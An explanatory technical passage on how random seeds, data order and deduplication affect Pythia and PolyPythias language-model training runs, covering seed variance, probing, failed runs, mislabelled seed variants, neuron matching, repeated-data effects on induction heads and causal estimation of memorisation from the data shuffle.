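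The precursor was a set of 25 runs of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, introduced in *The MultiBERTs* (2021). Van der Wal and colleagues note that only five of those runs have intermediate checkpoints, 28 for each run. *The MultiBERTs* also proposes the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for estimating the uncertainty in a difference between two training procedures. It accounts for the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the limited number of test examples together. A bootstrap repeatedly samples the existing results with replacement, recomputes the difference each time and uses the variation among the answers as the uncertainty. Resampling only the test sentences of a probe would give an interval that describes two particular models and leaves out variation between seeds.

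Benchmarks can also inflate the apparent spread between seeds. In PolyPythias, scores for gender bias varied widely from seed to seed, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this variation came more from small, unreliable benchmarks than from real differences between the models.

### Similar scores from different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds. The individual answers were not. They compared each run with the original one, seed 0, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance:

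κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of questions on which the two models choose the same answer and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. If models choose each of four options equally often, p_e is 0.25 and a kappa of 0.5 means the same answer on 62.5% of questions.

The early peak does not show that the runs had learned the same things. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were at first giving the same wrong default answer. At the two smallest sizes, kappa may also reflect a difference in training corpus. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection on Hugging Face lists the deduplicated 14-million- and 31-million-parameter models beside nine runs on the standard Pile. This is consistent with the baseline mix-up that Pythia Paths reports.

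Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven linguistic tasks: coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), syntactic dependencies, named entities, parts of speech, semantic tags, sentiment and topic. Each probe used a learned weighted average of all layers. Its training loss penalised complexity as well as errors, because an unrestricted probe can learn to map even random vectors to the right labels.

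The probes' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight, began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until step 10,000. Most then stayed level, except in the smaller models. The description length that the probes needed, relative to the untrained model, followed a similar course. The correlation between curves from different model sizes, averaged over seeds and pairs of sizes, was 0.99 for F1 and 0.98 for description length.

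To see how much the encoding itself was still changing, they measured the angle between the subspaces that the probes used at consecutive checkpoints. An angle of 0° means the probes use the same directions at both checkpoints, and an angle of 90° means the directions are orthogonal. The angle rose until step 1,000, stayed high until step 10,000 and then settled near 20° by the end of training. Part of this decline may come from the falling learning rate, which the angle roughly followed.

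The 20° angle is between checkpoints within one run, not between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues write that representations "remain similar across seeds", but their results support only the claim that the representations carry similar amounts of linguistic information and change at a similar pace. Two models could meet both conditions and still encode a part of speech in unrelated directions.

### Two failed runs at 410 million parameters

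Van der Wal and colleagues standardised the final accuracy of each run against the other seeds of its size, on the four benchmarks where all models beat chance. Only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model fell more than two standard deviations from the mean. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

The same runs stood out in an analysis of the weights. For every checkpoint, van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics such as the norm of the weights and the variance of their singular values. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assigns each checkpoint to one of five states and estimates how runs move between them. They called a run's path through the states its training map. Stable runs passed through the states in one direction. Seeds 3 and 4 entered state 2 too early, never moved on to state 3 and later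 returned to an earlier state. Both runs left the normal path long before their benchmark scores fell.

The number of checkpoints a run spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in final performance at 410 million parameters. But the regression fits about five numbers to ten runs, and one outlier, seed 4, accounts for most of the variance. At 160 million parameters, where no run failed, these counts explained 3%. The maps were also of little use for forecasting, since van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction.

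A single failed run can hide a real effect. In the invented example with ten seeds per recipe, if one run with reasoning data scored 0.15 below the other nine, that recipe's average would fall by 0.015, its standard deviation would rise from 0.02 to about 0.05, and the gap between the recipes would shrink from 3.4 standard errors to 0.9. The researcher could leave out runs with loss spikes, provided that the same rule applies to both recipes and was fixed before anyone looked at the probe results. The conclusion would then hold only for stable runs. If the reasoning data made training less stable, leaving out the failed run would hide that effect.

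Seeds also affect when changes happen during training. At 160 million parameters, the runs moved from one state to the next at nearly the same steps, with a spread of at most 1,600 steps. At 410 million, even without the two outliers, the first transition came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps. If a feature appears 10,000 steps earlier under a new recipe, the seed alone may explain the difference, depending on how much the feature's timing varies between seeds.

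### Separating starting weights from batches

Each new seed in the main PolyPythias set changes both the starting weights and the batch composition. The ten runs therefore show how much results vary when a model is retrained from scratch, but they don't isolate the effect of data order. EleutherAI also lists six runs of the 160-million-parameter model that are meant to separate these effects. Three "data-seed" runs should differ from the original only in the data seed, and three "weight-seed" runs only in the starting weights.

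The description is wrong for the weight-seed runs. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared the released checkpoints with the original Pythia-160M. The weight-seed models had different random weights at step 0, but by step 1 their weights were identical to the original's. The first step has a learning rate of zero and should not change any weights, so something had evidently reset them. Padding rows in the embedding matrix, which no training text uses, confirmed that the finished models descended from the reset weights.

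Tang and colleagues checked the data order by looking at which rare tokens' embeddings had not yet changed at early checkpoints, since different shuffles leave different tokens untouched. The weight-seed runs shared the original's data order, as intended, so in effect both their starting weights and their data matched the original's. The different seeds left a trace only in the optimiser, where Adam's running averages still contained a gradient computed from the discarded weights.

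| 160-million runs | Starting weights | Batches | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| seed1 to seed9 | New | New | Spread between complete retrainings |
| data-seed1 to 3 | Same as original | New | Effect of new batches from one starting point |
| weight-seed1 to 3, as released | Same as original from step 1 | Same as original | Near-repeats of the original run |
| Retrained by Tang and colleagues | New | Same as original | Effect of new starting weights |

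The data-seed runs share the original run's starting weights, but their shuffles do not match those of seed1 to seed3, contrary to the suite's description. If they had matched, comparing seed1 with data-seed1 would have isolated the effect of the starting weights.

The error affects at least one published conclusion. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far each training example moves a model's weights towards their final values. Literary texts moved the weights in that direction relatively strongly early in training, while texts on science and computing became more influential later. This pattern held across most seeds, though not in the failed 410-million seed 3 run. It was highly consistent among the weight-seed runs and somewhat more variable among the data-seed runs, so Nishida and colleagues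 infer that data order may matter more than initialisation. But the weight-seed runs all used the same initialisation, so their consistency doesn't show how much initialisation matters, although the results for the data-seed runs remain valid.

Tang and colleagues trained new models with different starting weights but the original data order. They used these models to study subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through apparently unrelated text. They fine-tuned a "teacher" to prefer an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on those numbers. They counted a student as a success if it was more likely to name that animal than the model in every control run.

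When teacher and student came from the same Pythia-160M model, 97% of student runs succeeded. The success rate was 47% for pairs with the same starting weights but different data order, 16% for pairs with the same order but different weights, and 19% for pairs that shared neither. Shared starting weights mattered more than shared data order. But this is a behavioural result from a handful of models, and in a related test on OLMo models with one billion parameters, a shared corpus mattered more than shared starting weights. The success rate in that test was 37% for pairs with the same starting weights and different corpora, and 48% for pairs with the same corpus and different weights.

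The new runs also showed that a seed does not fully determine the result. Tang and colleagues repeated the original run with the same seeds and software version, but on 8 processors instead of 32. This changes the order in which the hardware adds up gradients, which causes small rounding differences that can accumulate over training. In the subliminal-learning test, the repeat was only about as close to the original as a model trained from the same weights on differently ordered data. Another repeat used newer software, which turned out to have a different learning-rate schedule. A control run therefore needs the same seed, software and hardware as the altered run.

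Even correct single-factor runs would not show how much each factor contributes, because starting weights that do well with one data order may do badly with another. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports fine-tuning runs for every combination of several final-layer initialisations and several data orders. With either factor held fixed, the standard deviation of performance was only slightly lower than across all runs. If the two factors' effects simply added up, the variances left after fixing each one would sum to the total, so they could not both be close to it. Much of the variation must therefore have come from how particular initialisations and data orders combined.

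*The FID Lottery* (2026) describes a similar pattern in image generators. Varying only the starting weights reproduced about 67% of the full standard deviation between seeds, and varying only the random noise used in training reproduced about 77%. These are 45% and 59% of the variance, which add up to more than 100% even before counting data order. Nobody has measured this interaction in Pythia's pretraining with a full set of seed combinations. The data-seed runs all begin from the same weights, so the spread among them might be larger or smaller from another start.

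### Comparing parts that have no common numbering

Heads and neurons do not correspond between separately started runs because of a symmetry in the network. A feed-forward layer without its bias terms computes W₂ g(W₁x), where g acts on each neuron separately. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

W₂Pᵀ g(PW₁x) = W₂ g(W₁x)

so the layer with reordered neurons has different weight matrices but gives exactly the same output. The heads in a layer can be reordered in the same way, because the model adds up their outputs. Training has no reason to put a given function at the same index in two runs, so a researcher must either ignore the index or match the units first.

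Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used a measure that doesn't depend on a head's index. He studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, and recorded the highest such attention in any head at each checkpoint. This maximum rose sharply around step 1,000 in all the models. The layer where these heads formed was less predictable. Among the 14-million-parameter models, for example, they tended to appear in layer 3 or 4.

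Trott reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the curves of two seeds of the same size. Correlation is a lenient test here, because two curves that both start near zero and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly even if they end at different heights. He also used only 16 checkpoints, four of them after step 1,000, so differences of a few hundred steps could go unnoticed. To compare recipes, a researcher should look at the standard deviation of the final score and of the step at which the score passes a fixed threshold. The maximum over heads can also mislead, because a run that divides a function between two heads may have a lower maximum even though the model performs the function equally well.

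Runs with different seeds can also be compared by their outputs, which doesn't require matching their internal parts. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far two seeds' next-token probability distributions differ, and defines convergence as the negative of its expected value. This measure detects differences that a correlation would miss, such as one model being systematically more confident than another, but it doesn't show which internal parts produced them.

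Only a small fraction of individual neurons can be matched across seeds. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) computed the correlation of activations over 100 million tokens for every pair of neurons across five seeds of GPT-2. They found that 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. If a neuron in a model trained with recipe A has no counterpart in a model trained with recipe B, that is therefore not evidence that the recipe had an effect, because most neurons would have no counterpart in another run of A either.

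The few neurons that do match across runs seem to be stable. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed them through three checkpoints of five GPT-2 runs and found that they mostly persisted, especially in deeper layers. Disabling them also noticeably changed the models' predictions. A researcher can use these neurons to compare training recipes, but the conclusions would not extend to the rest of the network.

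Comparing weights directly can be misleading, even after matching the units. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes two heads in a small two-layer model that could be disabled with almost no effect on the loss. Their weights were as large as those of working heads and differed widely between seeds, because training did not push them towards a common solution. They accounted for a substantial part of the measured difference in weights but almost none of the difference in behaviour.

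Branches largely avoid the alignment problem because two runs resumed from the same checkpoint start with the same heads. Head 3 in layer 5, for example, has any function it has already acquired in both runs. Sharing only step 0 helps much less, since the heads have no functions yet, and the data-seed models ended training about as far from the original in their weights as the near-repeats did. Heads can still change function in a long branch, as the name-mover head in Pythia-160M did, so the researcher should search all the heads again at the end.

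## Comparing models trained on ordinary and deduplicated data

Pythia includes two models of each size, one trained on the ordinary Pile and one on a deduplicated copy, with otherwise similar training. Researchers can compare them to study the effect of deduplication without training models themselves. But deduplication brought several other changes with it, and the cleanest comparisons use only part of each training run.

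### How near-deduplication works

Biderman and colleagues removed near-duplicates with a method called MinHashLSH and a similarity threshold of 0.87. The method treats a document as a set of short, overlapping word sequences. The similarity of documents A and B is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two documents with 1,000 sequences each must share about 931 of them to reach 0.87.

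Comparing every pair of documents in the Pile would take too long, so the method uses two shortcuts. The first, MinHash, uses a hash function to turn each word sequence in a document into a random-looking number, then keeps only the smallest. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of numbers, and the share of positions where two lists match estimates J.

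The second shortcut, locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), cuts each list into b bands of r numbers. Two documents become candidates for removal only if they agree on at least one whole band, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of 20 numbers, for example, this probability is almost 1 for a similarity of 0.95, about 0.72 for 0.87 and below 0.02 for 0.70. The filter is therefore approximate. It also compares whole documents, so a licence notice repeated in thousands of otherwise different pages stays in the data. Paraphrases and translations also remain.

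### What changed along with the duplicates

Deduplication left about 207 billion tokens, but the deduplicated models still trained on about 300 billion:

299.9 billion / 207 billion ≈ 1.45 passes

207 billion / 2,097,152 tokens per step ≈ 98,700 steps

The deduplicated model begins its second pass over the data near step 98,700, between the checkpoints at steps 98,000 and 99,000. For the remaining 31% of the run, it trains only on documents it has already seen. The ordinary model never finishes its first pass over its 334 billion tokens. Late in training, the deduplicated model may therefore see more repetition than the ordinary one. Lesci and colleagues point out that the second pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences, so a document may appear alongside different ones the second time.

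Removing documents also changed the contents of the batches from the first training step onward, and probably changed the data mixture. The Pile upsamples some sources by deliberately including extra copies of them. If the filter removed those copies, these sources make up a smaller share of the deduplicated data, and the paired models' training data differs in subject matter as well as in repetition.

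There is also only one deduplicated run per size, since the new PolyPythias runs all use the ordinary Pile.

All models trained on one copy of the Pile saw the same batches in the same order, so the eight sizes are not independent repetitions of the experiment. A peculiarity of one shuffle could make an internal measure higher in all eight deduplicated models, or lower in all eight. Chance could therefore produce such agreement more often than the 0.8% of the time that eight independent coin tosses all agree.

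### Comparisons before and across the epoch boundary

Comparing the two models at the same step, up to step 98,000, avoids the second pass over the data. Both models have trained on the same number of tokens and have the same learning rate at that step. A difference between them reflects the combined effects of removing duplicates, the text that replaced them, the new batches and any change in the data mixture.

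Another weakness of very early checkpoints is that the ordinary model has trained on hardly any duplicates yet. The shuffle scatters the copies of a document over 334 billion tokens. If a document has two copies, the chance that the model has trained on both is roughly the square of the fraction of the corpus it has processed.

| Step | Share of the ordinary Pile read | Chance of having seen both copies |
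|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 98,000 | 62% | 38% |
| 143,000 | 90% | 81% |

In most Pythia models, induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. By then, even a document with 1,000 copies has appeared only about six times. So if induction heads form at the same step in the ordinary and deduplicated models, that doesn't show that duplicates have no effect on them. Among checkpoints before the second pass begins, the two models differ most in how many duplicates they have seen at step 98,000.

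Checkpoints from before and after the boundary in the deduplicated run can be used to study the effect of repeating documents the model has already seen, rather than the effect of removing duplicates from a corpus. The checkpoints nearest the boundary are too close together for most purposes, because the one at step 99,000 includes only about 300 steps of the second pass. A researcher could instead compare steps 98,000 and 108,000, and use the twin trained on ordinary data to see how much the measure changes over the same steps without a second pass.

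Researchers are most likely to download the final checkpoints, but a difference between these checkpoints could come from removing duplicates, from the second pass or from both.

Biderman and colleagues compared benchmark scores across the boundary between the first and second passes and found no evidence that the second pass lowered them. This is what research on repeating whole corpora would predict. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work as showing that up to about four passes do almost no harm. That work, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), also reports that 59 passes were best for models with 146 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens of web text, both with and without extra deduplication.

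### What researchers have found in the twins

Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication on language-modelling benchmarks, contrary to several earlier studies. They suggest that the Pile's deliberate upsampling may not cause the harm expected from duplicates, or that the other studies used lower-quality data.

The test text also affects the comparison. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that models trained on deduplicated web text were worse than those trained on the original text at predicting validation texts that had near-copies in the original training data. On validation texts without such copies, the smaller models tested performed about equally well with either training set. Testing a probe on sentences from the Pile could favour the ordinary twin for the same reason. The prefix-matching score avoids this problem because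 it uses random tokens.

Memorisation is the best-documented difference between the models trained on ordinary data and those trained on deduplicated data. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. The ordinary Pythia-12B had memorised 1.62% of its training sequences. The deduplicated models had memorised slightly less, but the paper shows their shares only in a chart, without an exact figure for the 12B model.

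Each model was tested on its own training data, so the comparison can count the same passage a different number of times for each model. If both models had memorised a passage that appeared three times in the ordinary data, it could count three times for the ordinary model and once for the other. Part of the small difference could therefore come from duplicates in the test data rather than from the models. A fairer test would use one list of passages that occur in both corpora.

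Biderman and colleagues suggest that the second pass may have offset some of the benefit of deduplication. A rough estimate of this effect comes from the 2021 deduplication study, which measured how much of a model's unprompted output was copied from the training data. After one pass, the share was 1.926% for a model trained on the original web text and 0.189% for one trained on the same text with near-duplicates removed. After two passes, the shares were 1.571% and 0.264%. The second pass increased copying in the deduplicated model, but it still copied only about a sixth as much as the other model. The two studies use different measures and corpora, but the second pass alone seems unlikely to explain why the difference in Pythia is so small.

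There is less evidence about the internals of the paired models. In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues (2024) tracked the weights of the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. In the 70-million-parameter model, the weights spread out gradually until about step 80,000, then separated into two groups, one positive and one negative. The same separation happened in the 160-million-parameter model at about step 105,000. They report similar behaviour for models trained on each version of the Pile.

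That claim has weak support. Nicolini and colleagues list their 14- and 31-million-parameter models as trained on the ordinary Pile, and their 70-million to 1-billion-parameter models as trained on the deduplicated Pile, so no size appears in both versions. The two smallest may also be mislabelled, because they were downloaded before EleutherAI corrected a mix-up of ordinary and deduplicated models at those sizes. All six models may therefore have been trained on deduplicated data. Nicolini and colleagues also suggest that duplicates may delay the separation of the weights, but these models can't be used to test that.

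Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) compared two 410-million-parameter models, one trained on ordinary data and the other on deduplicated data. It measured how often a chain of most likely next tokens ends in one token repeating itself, and found similar rates for the two models (0.458 and 0.427).

Direct comparisons of attention heads, features or probes between the ordinary and deduplicated versions of a model seem to be rare. Many studies use only one version. The Pythia models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) are all deduplicated, as are the three models of different sizes whose features *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) compares. Measuring the highest prefix-matching score in all sixteen Pythia models up to step 98,000 would require no new training.

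### How repeated text can damage induction heads

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives good reason to expect duplicates to affect induction heads. Hernandez and colleagues trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique text and 10% came from a repeated pool. They varied the size of the pool, so the same 10% could be a large pool seen a few times or a tiny one seen thousands of times. The test text contained none of the repeated data.

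Repeated data did the most harm when the number of repeats was moderate, and little harm when there were few or very many. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was repeating 0.1% of the data about 100 times, which reduced its performance nearly to that of a model with 340 million.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising the pool uses up capacity that the model needs for other text. They estimate that an 800-million model has a loss of about 2.0 per token on ordinary text and a 400-million model about 2.2, while memorised text has a loss of zero. If memorising the pool reduced the larger model to the level of the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss would be

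0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training would favour memorisation even though the model became worse on new text. With few repeats, the pool is too large to memorise, and with very many it is small enough that memorising it takes little capacity.

Repeated training data harmed copying much more than general performance. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated eleven times. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful repeat count, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size trained on unique text. Their general test loss matched that of models smaller by a factor of at most 1.15. For the prefix-matching score, the paper reports an equivalent reduction in model size by a factor of 1.47 on average in one place and 2 in another.

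The evidence on induction heads is weaker than the evidence on copying. Prefix matching worsened disproportionately only when repeats made up roughly 3 to 20% of the tokens, whereas copying worsened at every share tested. In one two-layer model, a head that stores fixed associations between particular tokens seemed to have replaced the induction head. Hernandez and colleagues also investigated whether induction heads had become less active or other heads were interfering with them, but found no clear evidence for either.

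Still, these experiments support a causal claim better than the Pythia twins do, because the researchers deliberately varied the amount of repetition and kept the length of training constant.

Deduplication removes repeated documents but leaves most of the repetition within each document. A novel still repeats its characters' names after a second copy is removed. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that induction heads need pairs of tokens that recur within the model's context. It measures how often a token recurs and how often the same token follows it again.

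### Which repeat counts are harmful

Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer methods. They trained models from 34 to 344 million parameters and scaled the amount of data with model size. They again made 10% of the tokens repeats, and loss again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0 to 4.2% higher than without repetition. The 34-million model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens. The 344-million model did worst with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. Its loss then matched that of a model trained on unique text with two-thirds of the compute.

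They measured only loss, not attention heads or features. They also found a similar peak in a linear regression that sees only some of the variables that determine the outcome. A linear regression has no attention heads, so repeated data can produce such a peak without damaging induction heads. The damage that Hernandez and colleagues found may therefore accompany the higher loss without being its main cause.

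Both teams fitted power laws relating harmful repeat counts to the number of parameters, N. Chudnovsky and colleagues put the worst count at 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^−0.96. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the lower and upper limits of the range in which the damage is at least half its maximum, with exponents of about −0.56 and −0.50 respectively. For four Pythia sizes, the formulas give the following repeat counts.

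| Parameters | Harmful range, fit by Hernandez and colleagues | Worst count, fit by Chudnovsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 170 to 6,100 | 680 |
| 410 million | 63 to 2,500 | 120 |
| 1 billion | 38 to 1,600 | 53 |
| 12 billion | 10 to 470 | 5 |

The values for 12 billion parameters are extrapolated far beyond the sizes that either team tested, and the two formulas give different results there. Pythia's training budget also differs from those in both experiments. But for the smaller sizes, both formulas suggest that a text has to occur dozens or hundreds of times to do much harm.

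This makes a null result on the twins hard to interpret, because repeated data might badly damage induction heads in general without causing a visible difference between the twins. If most duplicates in the Pile occur only two or three times, they fall below the harmful range for the smaller models, and removing them should hardly change the induction heads. The same would be true if some texts occurred hundreds of times but made up a tiny share of the tokens. Vera Zúñiga makes this point about his own result.

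Researchers could check this with the released data by counting how often each near-duplicate occurs in the ordinary run's batches and calculating the share of tokens at each repeat count. If few texts fell within the harmful range, a null result would provide little evidence about repetition in general.

What counts as a duplicate may also depend on the size of the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) computed gradients for 1,000 documents and altered versions of them, including translations. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights. In weak models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In stronger models they were clearly more alike, so training on both versions is closer to training on the same text twice.

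Kazdan and colleagues express the consequence as an effective number of documents,

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

where n is the number of documents seen, K the number of distinct meanings among them and ρ the degree to which gradients depend on meaning instead of wording. If a model sees a million documents drawn from a million meanings, n_eff is about 910,000 when ρ is 0.1 and 560,000 when ρ is 0.8. So the same corpus is effectively smaller for a more capable model.

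If this is right, MinHashLSH did not deduplicate the data equally well for all the Pythia models. It removed the same documents for every size, but the paraphrases it left may act more like duplicates for the 12-billion-parameter model than for the 70-million one. If the difference between twins changes with size, the remaining paraphrases could therefore contribute to that change, as could the removed copies. However, Kazdan and colleagues couldn't train models large enough to recognise paraphrases as duplicates, so they used exact copies instead. They found that training on documents drawn from a limited pool hurt larger models more than smaller ones, but did not test whether paraphrases have the same effect.

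## Using the known order of the data inside one run

Comparing the ordinary and deduplicated Pythia models tests a change to the whole training corpus, and there is only one pair per size. A single run allows many smaller comparisons. Each text enters training at a recorded step, so at any checkpoint the model has trained on some texts and not yet on others, and a random shuffle decided which. Researchers can use this random order to estimate how training on a text changed the model, without training any models themselves.

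### A shuffle as a random assignment

In a medical trial, a coin toss decides who receives the drug, so the two groups differ only by chance before treatment. Shuffling the training data assigns texts to steps in much the same way. A physics abstract is as likely to appear at step 5,000 as at step 80,000, regardless of its subject or difficulty. If the finished model predicts the texts from step 80,000 better than those from step 5,000, subject or difficulty can explain the gap only if the two sets happen to differ by chance.

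Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) state this condition formally in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They represent a run as a list of pairs (xⁱ, tᵢ), where the model trained on text xⁱ at step tᵢ. The data are shuffled if, for any reordering σ of the steps, the pairs (xⁱ, σ(tᵢ)) have the same probability distribution as the pairs (xⁱ, tᵢ). This means the recorded order was no more likely than any other.

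The known order of the training data allows an exact statistical test. The researcher computes the rank correlation between each text's log-probability and its training step, then repeats the calculation 999 times, randomly shuffling the steps each time. If the order had no influence on the model, the recorded order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the highest of the 1,000 values.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model assigns higher probability to texts that came later in its training. The trend is clear only over many texts, because individual texts vary a great deal. The non-deduplicated model of the same size serves as a control because it was trained on its data in an unrelated order. Its log-probabilities for the same texts had almost no correlation with their order in the deduplicated model's training. If the later texts had been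 easier to predict, both models would have shown the trend.

The test was meant to show whether someone's model descends from a given base model. For more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases, so traces of the pretraining order usually survive fine-tuning.

The assignment of texts to training steps is only close to random, and only within a stage, because a midtraining mixture contains different texts from the pretraining data. A text with copies elsewhere in the corpus appears at several training steps, not just the one recorded for a single copy. The record must also match what the model was trained on, and Lesci and colleagues left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model for this reason.

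### Estimating the missing outcome

Lesci and colleagues use the shuffle to estimate how much training on a text at step g changes the model's log-probability for that text at a later checkpoint c. Write Y_c(x; g) for the log-probability of text x at checkpoint c if the model trains on x at step g, and Y_c(x; ∞) for its value if the model never trains on x. G(x) is the step at which x actually came up. The average effect is

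τ(g, c) = E[ Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞) | G(x) = g ]

where the expectation covers the texts that the model trained on at step g. The checkpoint gives the first term directly. The second is the counterfactual.

The simplest way to estimate the log-probability a model would have assigned to a text without training on it is to average the log-probabilities it assigns to held-out texts. This works if the held-out texts come from the same distribution as the training texts, which isn't always true. For example, developers may remove duplicates from the training data but not from the validation data. The estimate is also noisy because texts differ so much in difficulty.

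The difference-in-differences estimator, a standard tool in economics, uses the change over time instead. It needs two assumptions. The first, called no anticipation, is that training on a text has no effect before it happens. At step g − 1, the average for the batch is therefore what it would have been without any training on it:

E[ Y_{g−1}(x; ∞) | G(x) = g ] = E[ Y_{g−1}(x; g) | G(x) = g ]

The other assumption, parallel trends, is that without this training the batch would have changed by the same average amount as the held-out texts:

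E[ Y_c(x; ∞) − Y_{g−1}(x; ∞) | G(x) = g ] = E[ Y_c(x; ∞) − Y_{g−1}(x; ∞) | G(x) = ∞ ]

Write Ȳ_c(g) for the observed average of the trained batch at checkpoint c and Ȳ_c(∞) for that of the held-out texts. Combining the two assumptions gives an estimate of the missing term:

Ȳ_{g−1}(g) + [ Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞) ]

This is the batch's starting value plus the change in the held-out texts. Subtracting it from the observed Ȳ_c(g) gives the estimator:

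τ̂(g, c) = [ Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g) ] − [ Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞) ]

An invented example shows the calculation, with log-probabilities averaged per token.

| | Before step g | At checkpoint c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained batch | −2.40 | −2.10 | 0.30 |
| Held-out texts | −2.41 | −2.36 | 0.05 |
| Estimate for the batch without training on it | −2.40 | −2.35 | 0.05 |

The effect is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. With natural logarithms, training made each token of the batch about 28% more probable on average. Comparing only the values at checkpoint c would give 0.26, which is slightly too high because the held-out texts were a little harder from the start. If they had been much harder and had gone from −2.60 to −2.55, that comparison would give 0.45, while difference-in-differences would still give 0.25.

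The estimator is usually also more precise, because subtracting a text's earlier score removes most of the variation in difficulty. Lesci and colleagues show that its variance is lower than that of the simple comparison whenever the correlation ρ between a text's scores at the two checkpoints is above 0.5. If ρ is 0.95 in both groups, the variance is 2(1 − ρ) = 0.1 times that of the simple comparison.

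If a copy of a text appeared earlier in the run, the model would already have learned from it, which would violate the no-anticipation assumption. Lesci and colleagues reduced this risk by using models trained on deduplicated data and, for the main results, checkpoints up to step 95,000, before the second pass over the data begins.

The method estimates averages for groups of texts but gives little information about any single text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows how large this difference is with a randomised experiment. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues re-ran the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B with added documents, choosing at random which document to insert from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared this run with the Allen Institute's own, which otherwise used the same data.

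For documents the model had not seen before, a single exposure raised the log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token, about a tenth of the invented effect. Even with the comparison run as a reference, the main test identified only 3.8% of inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%. With 13 matched pairs, however, a test at the 5% level had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents.

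### Memorisation by size, position and learning rate

Lesci and colleagues applied the estimator to six Pythia sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Since checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, they treated all texts in each 1,000-step block as if the model had trained on them at the same time. The estimate for a block at its own checkpoint therefore includes texts that the model trained on up to 1,000 steps earlier and may have begun to forget. They sampled 100 sequences from each block and 2,000 from the Pile's validation set, which EleutherAI confirmed it had not used for training.

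Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. In the 70-million-parameter model, it was no longer detectable at later checkpoints. In the others, memorisation of a text declined after the model trained on it and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. The 12-billion model's pattern across blocks and checkpoints was predictable from the 410-million model's pattern, but less so from those of the two smallest models.

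Texts from early in training had the largest immediate gain, but by step 95,000 the effect had become statistically insignificant for many blocks. At that point, memorization was strongest for the texts seen most recently. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both observations. At a high rate, each batch overwrites more of what the model learned from earlier batches. Later updates are smaller, so they have a weaker effect but also erase less.

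This explanation is plausible, but the design doesn't test it. The shuffle makes the texts at different positions comparable, so position causes the differences in their results. However, position determines both the learning rate and what the model has already learned, and these change together within one run. Separating their effects would require training on the same order with another learning-rate schedule.

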